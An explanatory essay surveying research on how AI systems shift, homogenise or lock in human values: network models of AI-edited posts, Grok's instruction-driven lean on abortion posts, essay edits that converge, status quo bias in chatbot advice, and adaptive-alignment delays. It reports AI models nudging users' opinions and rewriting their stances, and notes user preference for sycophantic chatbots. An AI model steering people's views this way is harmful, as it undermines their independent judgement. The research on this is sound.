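*x* = [*s* *x*₀ + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)*v*] / [1 − *m*(1 − *s*)]

The numerator adds the pull of the starting opinion to the pull of the AI. In the denominator, *m*(1 − *s*) is the share of each new opinion that comes from other people's current opinions. The larger this share is, the more the AI's pull accumulates as people read one another's posts.

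With the invented values *x*₀ = 0.5, *m* = 0.95 and *v* = 0.8, one edit changes *x* from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.515, a shift of 0.015.

| Stubbornness (*s*) | Equilibrium | Shift | Compared with one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.514 | 0.014 | 0.95 times |
| 0.3 | 0.531 | 0.031 | 2.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.593 | 0.093 | 6.2 times |

The shift grows because people read posts whose opinions the AI has shifted, change their minds a little, and write new posts that the AI shifts again. The network amplifies the bias whenever *m*(1 − *s*) exceeds *s*, which here means when stubbornness, *s*, is below about 0.49. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the biases they had measured in Gemma. When 60% of users had their posts on abortion edited, average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits.

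The formula also gives the shift in the average when people start with different opinions, as long as they are equally stubborn and influence one another equally. In the simulations, starting opinions cluster around 0.25 and 0.75. If half the population is in each cluster, the SD of starting opinions is about 0.27, so the shifts of 0.031 and 0.093 are about 0.12 SD and 0.35 SD. By comparison, a typical American attitude moves by 0.19 SD in thirty years.

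That comparison makes the AI's influence look large, because the worked example assumes that the AI edits every post. If it edited one post in ten, the shift at *s* = 0.1 would fall from 0.093 to 0.013. The model also assumes that readers take edited posts at face value and always move towards what they read, and that news, family and school have no influence after the start. It doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so reaching equilibrium could take a month or a century.

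Stubbornness matters most, and nobody has measured it for values. The panel surveys suggest that most adults return to settled views, which would mean a high *s* and little or no amplification. Every shift in the model is also reversible, because starting opinions never change. If LinkedIn or X removed the AI, the average in the example would go back to 0.5.

Children could make the temporary shift in the network model last. If a new generation grew up with the average of 0.593 as its starting opinion, its opinions would settle at 0.657, given the same AI and the same stubbornness. Each later generation would move closer to 0.8.

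### One sentence in the instructions

A company can easily choose the direction, as X's button shows. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the button from xAI's published instructions and asked Grok to explain 78 posts about abortion. In its explanations of pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it.

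They then removed the instructions one at a time. The lean came mainly from an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice posts was statistically significant. The posts date from 2016 and cover a single topic, so the test is only weak evidence of Grok's lean on other topics. But Gemma's edits had moved posts in favour of abortion. If two platforms push their users' views in opposite directions, national opinion may hardly change while the two groups move further apart.

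### Do people become more alike?

AI makes people's writing more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people with no firm opinion may have used it more.

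A second test avoids that problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the original drafts and the expert's comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' own revisions were fairly small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for better grammar. For example, one student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to fix the grammar changed this to say that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

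AI may also be changing what a profession rewards. An analysis cited by Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. AI may not have caused these differences, because reviewers who rely on it may differ from their colleagues in other ways. If it did, however, even researchers who never use a chatbot will have to satisfy the new criteria.

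AI can push people's values in the same direction without making people more alike, just as people in a field who all walk ten steps north stay as far apart as before. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted users in directions on Schwartz's circle that differed by only about 10 degrees, yet users' value rankings did not detectably converge. After the next task, when the common shift had nearly gone, users did differ less in how far they ranked their most important values above their least important ones.

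Researchers who look only for a loss of diversity could therefore miss a change in the average. They could also find that essays written with AI have become more similar even though people still disagree as much as ever.

### Could AI lock values in?

AI could also slow moral change. Models learn from what people have written, repeat it to users, and later learn from what those users write. Qiu, He and Chugh argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could entrench existing values and beliefs. They define lock-in as a whole population becoming confident in false beliefs through such feedback. In their mathematical model, lock-in occurs when the feedback loop is combined with too much trust in the AI. In their simulations, diversity falls well before beliefs become fixed, so this fall could serve as an early warning.

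*The Lock-in Hypothesis* looked for that warning in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of concepts in the conversations dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and stayed lower. The paper describes this as partial support for its hypothesis.

The data are weak evidence about values. A new version may attract different users or different tasks. It also gives different replies, which change what people type next even if their beliefs stay the same. A sudden drop on release fits these explanations at least as well as it fits a slow change in beliefs. People have also long disputed whether lock-in happens in markets at all. *What is lock-in?*, a forum post, quotes a claim that the danger exists mainly in the minds of theorists.

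*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) explains why this loop would be hard to break. Developers already worry about *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of other models lose information. They can limit it by filtering out AI-written text or commissioning new text from people. But neither method breaks the loop if AI has already influenced the people who write the new text. The only text free of AI influence would then be old, and a model trained on it would express old norms.

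Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody has studied the full feedback loop, in which people influenced by AI produce training data for the next model. They also think homogenisation is avoidable. Varied models, personalised answers and distrust of algorithms could weaken it, and AI may introduce some users to ideas they would not otherwise have encountered.

### Advice that favours existing policies

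*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, provides better evidence that AI could slow change. In one test case, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

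The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots in one study approved 70% of plans already in place and 34% of new ones. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that this part of the study covered 28,800 replies from six chatbots, and that only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering. Competition between the companies that make these chatbots would therefore do little to correct the bias toward existing plans.

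Press coverage made the effect sound larger than it was. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reported that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the rate of such advice roughly doubled.

Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of this bias. The chatbots were more likely to recommend an electric car to a Norwegian than to a Canadian, but in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

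People also tend to demand more evidence for making a change than for carrying on as before. Chatbots would slow change in a society only if they had more of this bias than the people they advise, or made those people more confident in it. A study of moral dilemmas suggests that chatbots may have more of it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people often prefer inaction to action, and that the models showed this preference more strongly.

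A preference for whatever exists can favor liberal or conservative positions, depending on what is already in place. It would have worked against legalizing same-sex marriage in 1990, when no American state allowed it, and would work against repealing it now. If chatbots had been common throughout that period, they might have slowed both the long rise in support for same-sex marriage and the recent fall.

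### Standstill or delay?

Whether AI stops values from changing or only delays the change depends on how quickly the AI adapts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, models people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and draws her back towards it, while experience draws her towards the values that suit current conditions, which keep changing.

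In a simplified case where everyone is alike and conditions change steadily, their equations give a simple result:

delay = (1 + *α*/*λ*) / *w*

Each year, experience moves her values a fraction *w* of the way toward current conditions, and the assistant moves its picture of her values a fraction *λ* of the way toward her actual values. The strength of the assistant's pull is *α*. The table sets *w* and *α* at 10%.

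| Yearly update to the assistant's picture (*λ*) | How far values trail behind conditions |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 years |
| 50% | 12 years |
| 10% | 20 years |
| 2% | 60 years |
| 0% (never updates) | Further every year |

As long as the assistant keeps learning, values eventually change as fast as conditions do, but with a delay. If it never learns, they permanently change at half that speed. For the first thirty years, an assistant that updated by 2% a year would slow change nearly as much as one that never learned. Simulations by Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that AI with a fixed alignment risks locking values in, and that adaptive alignment reduces this risk.

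The model leaves out the AI's own bias toward particular values, and assumes that some set of values is best suited to each period. The researchers acknowledge that the best-suited values are not necessarily morally right. For example, a British abolitionist in 1780 would have counted as poorly adapted to her times.

A personal assistant could also keep people from revising their own values. People often come to care about something only after trying it for another reason. A runner who joins a choir to please his wife may find after a year that music matters more to him than winning races. An assistant that knew only his recorded tastes might have suggested another running club, and he would not have discovered how much music could matter to him.

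The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar process, which he calls *value collapse*, in institutions that rely on simple measures. Once a school grades its pupils, they and their teachers pay attention to what the grades measure and may stop noticing curiosity or kindness. If they do, they lose the chance to discover that the grades were a poor summary of what they cared about. An AI that worked towards a fixed list of someone's goals could have this effect in many more areas of life.

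One objection is that people don't want their deepest values to change. Many parents would be horrified at the thought of no longer caring about their children. But they may also want to keep learning what caring for a child requires, and an assistant's fixed profile of them could prevent that too. We don't know how often profiles prevent such learning. Researchers could start by comparing the range of activities an assistant suggests after a year of use with the range the user's friends suggest.

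### What pushes back?

Models from different companies behave very differently on policy, so competition weakens any common push there. It does less to counter tendencies the models share, such as favoring existing policies or editing essays in the same direction. Models from countries with other moral traditions might help as they spread, but only if they express different values. Qwen, the Chinese model family in the editing experiment, showed largely the same biases as the rest.

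Users can resist too. In the essay experiment, 12 of the 55 people with access to a chatbot refused to let it write any of their text. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to argue for doing something new. But users have to suspect a bias before they would try this, and many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot. User choice therefore protects people better against a company's agenda than against a gradual hardening of their own views.

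If people notice a bias, they may react against it. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically slanted, and the network model does not include readers whose views move away from what they read. A backlash could also spread quickly if many people privately disliked AI-written posts and a few began to refuse them openly, as the guests did at the wedding.

Products also change faster than values. LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement feature in 2026, long before a moral value could be expected to reach the kind of equilibrium that Tsirtsis and colleagues calculate. A bias has to persist through many redesigns to affect a society for thirty years. A bias from the training text is more likely to do so than one from a line of instructions.

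Developers can retrain a model several times in the years a typical attitude takes to move by one or two percentage points, so a model can keep up with changing norms. But AI may already have influenced the norms reflected in the new training text, and the company decides which changes its model should follow. For example, acceptance of gay and lesbian relations fell in the United States after 2022, and a model that tracked public opinion would have become less accepting too. Its developer would have had to choose between preventing that change, which would hold the earlier norm in place, and allowing it, which would help spread the reversal.
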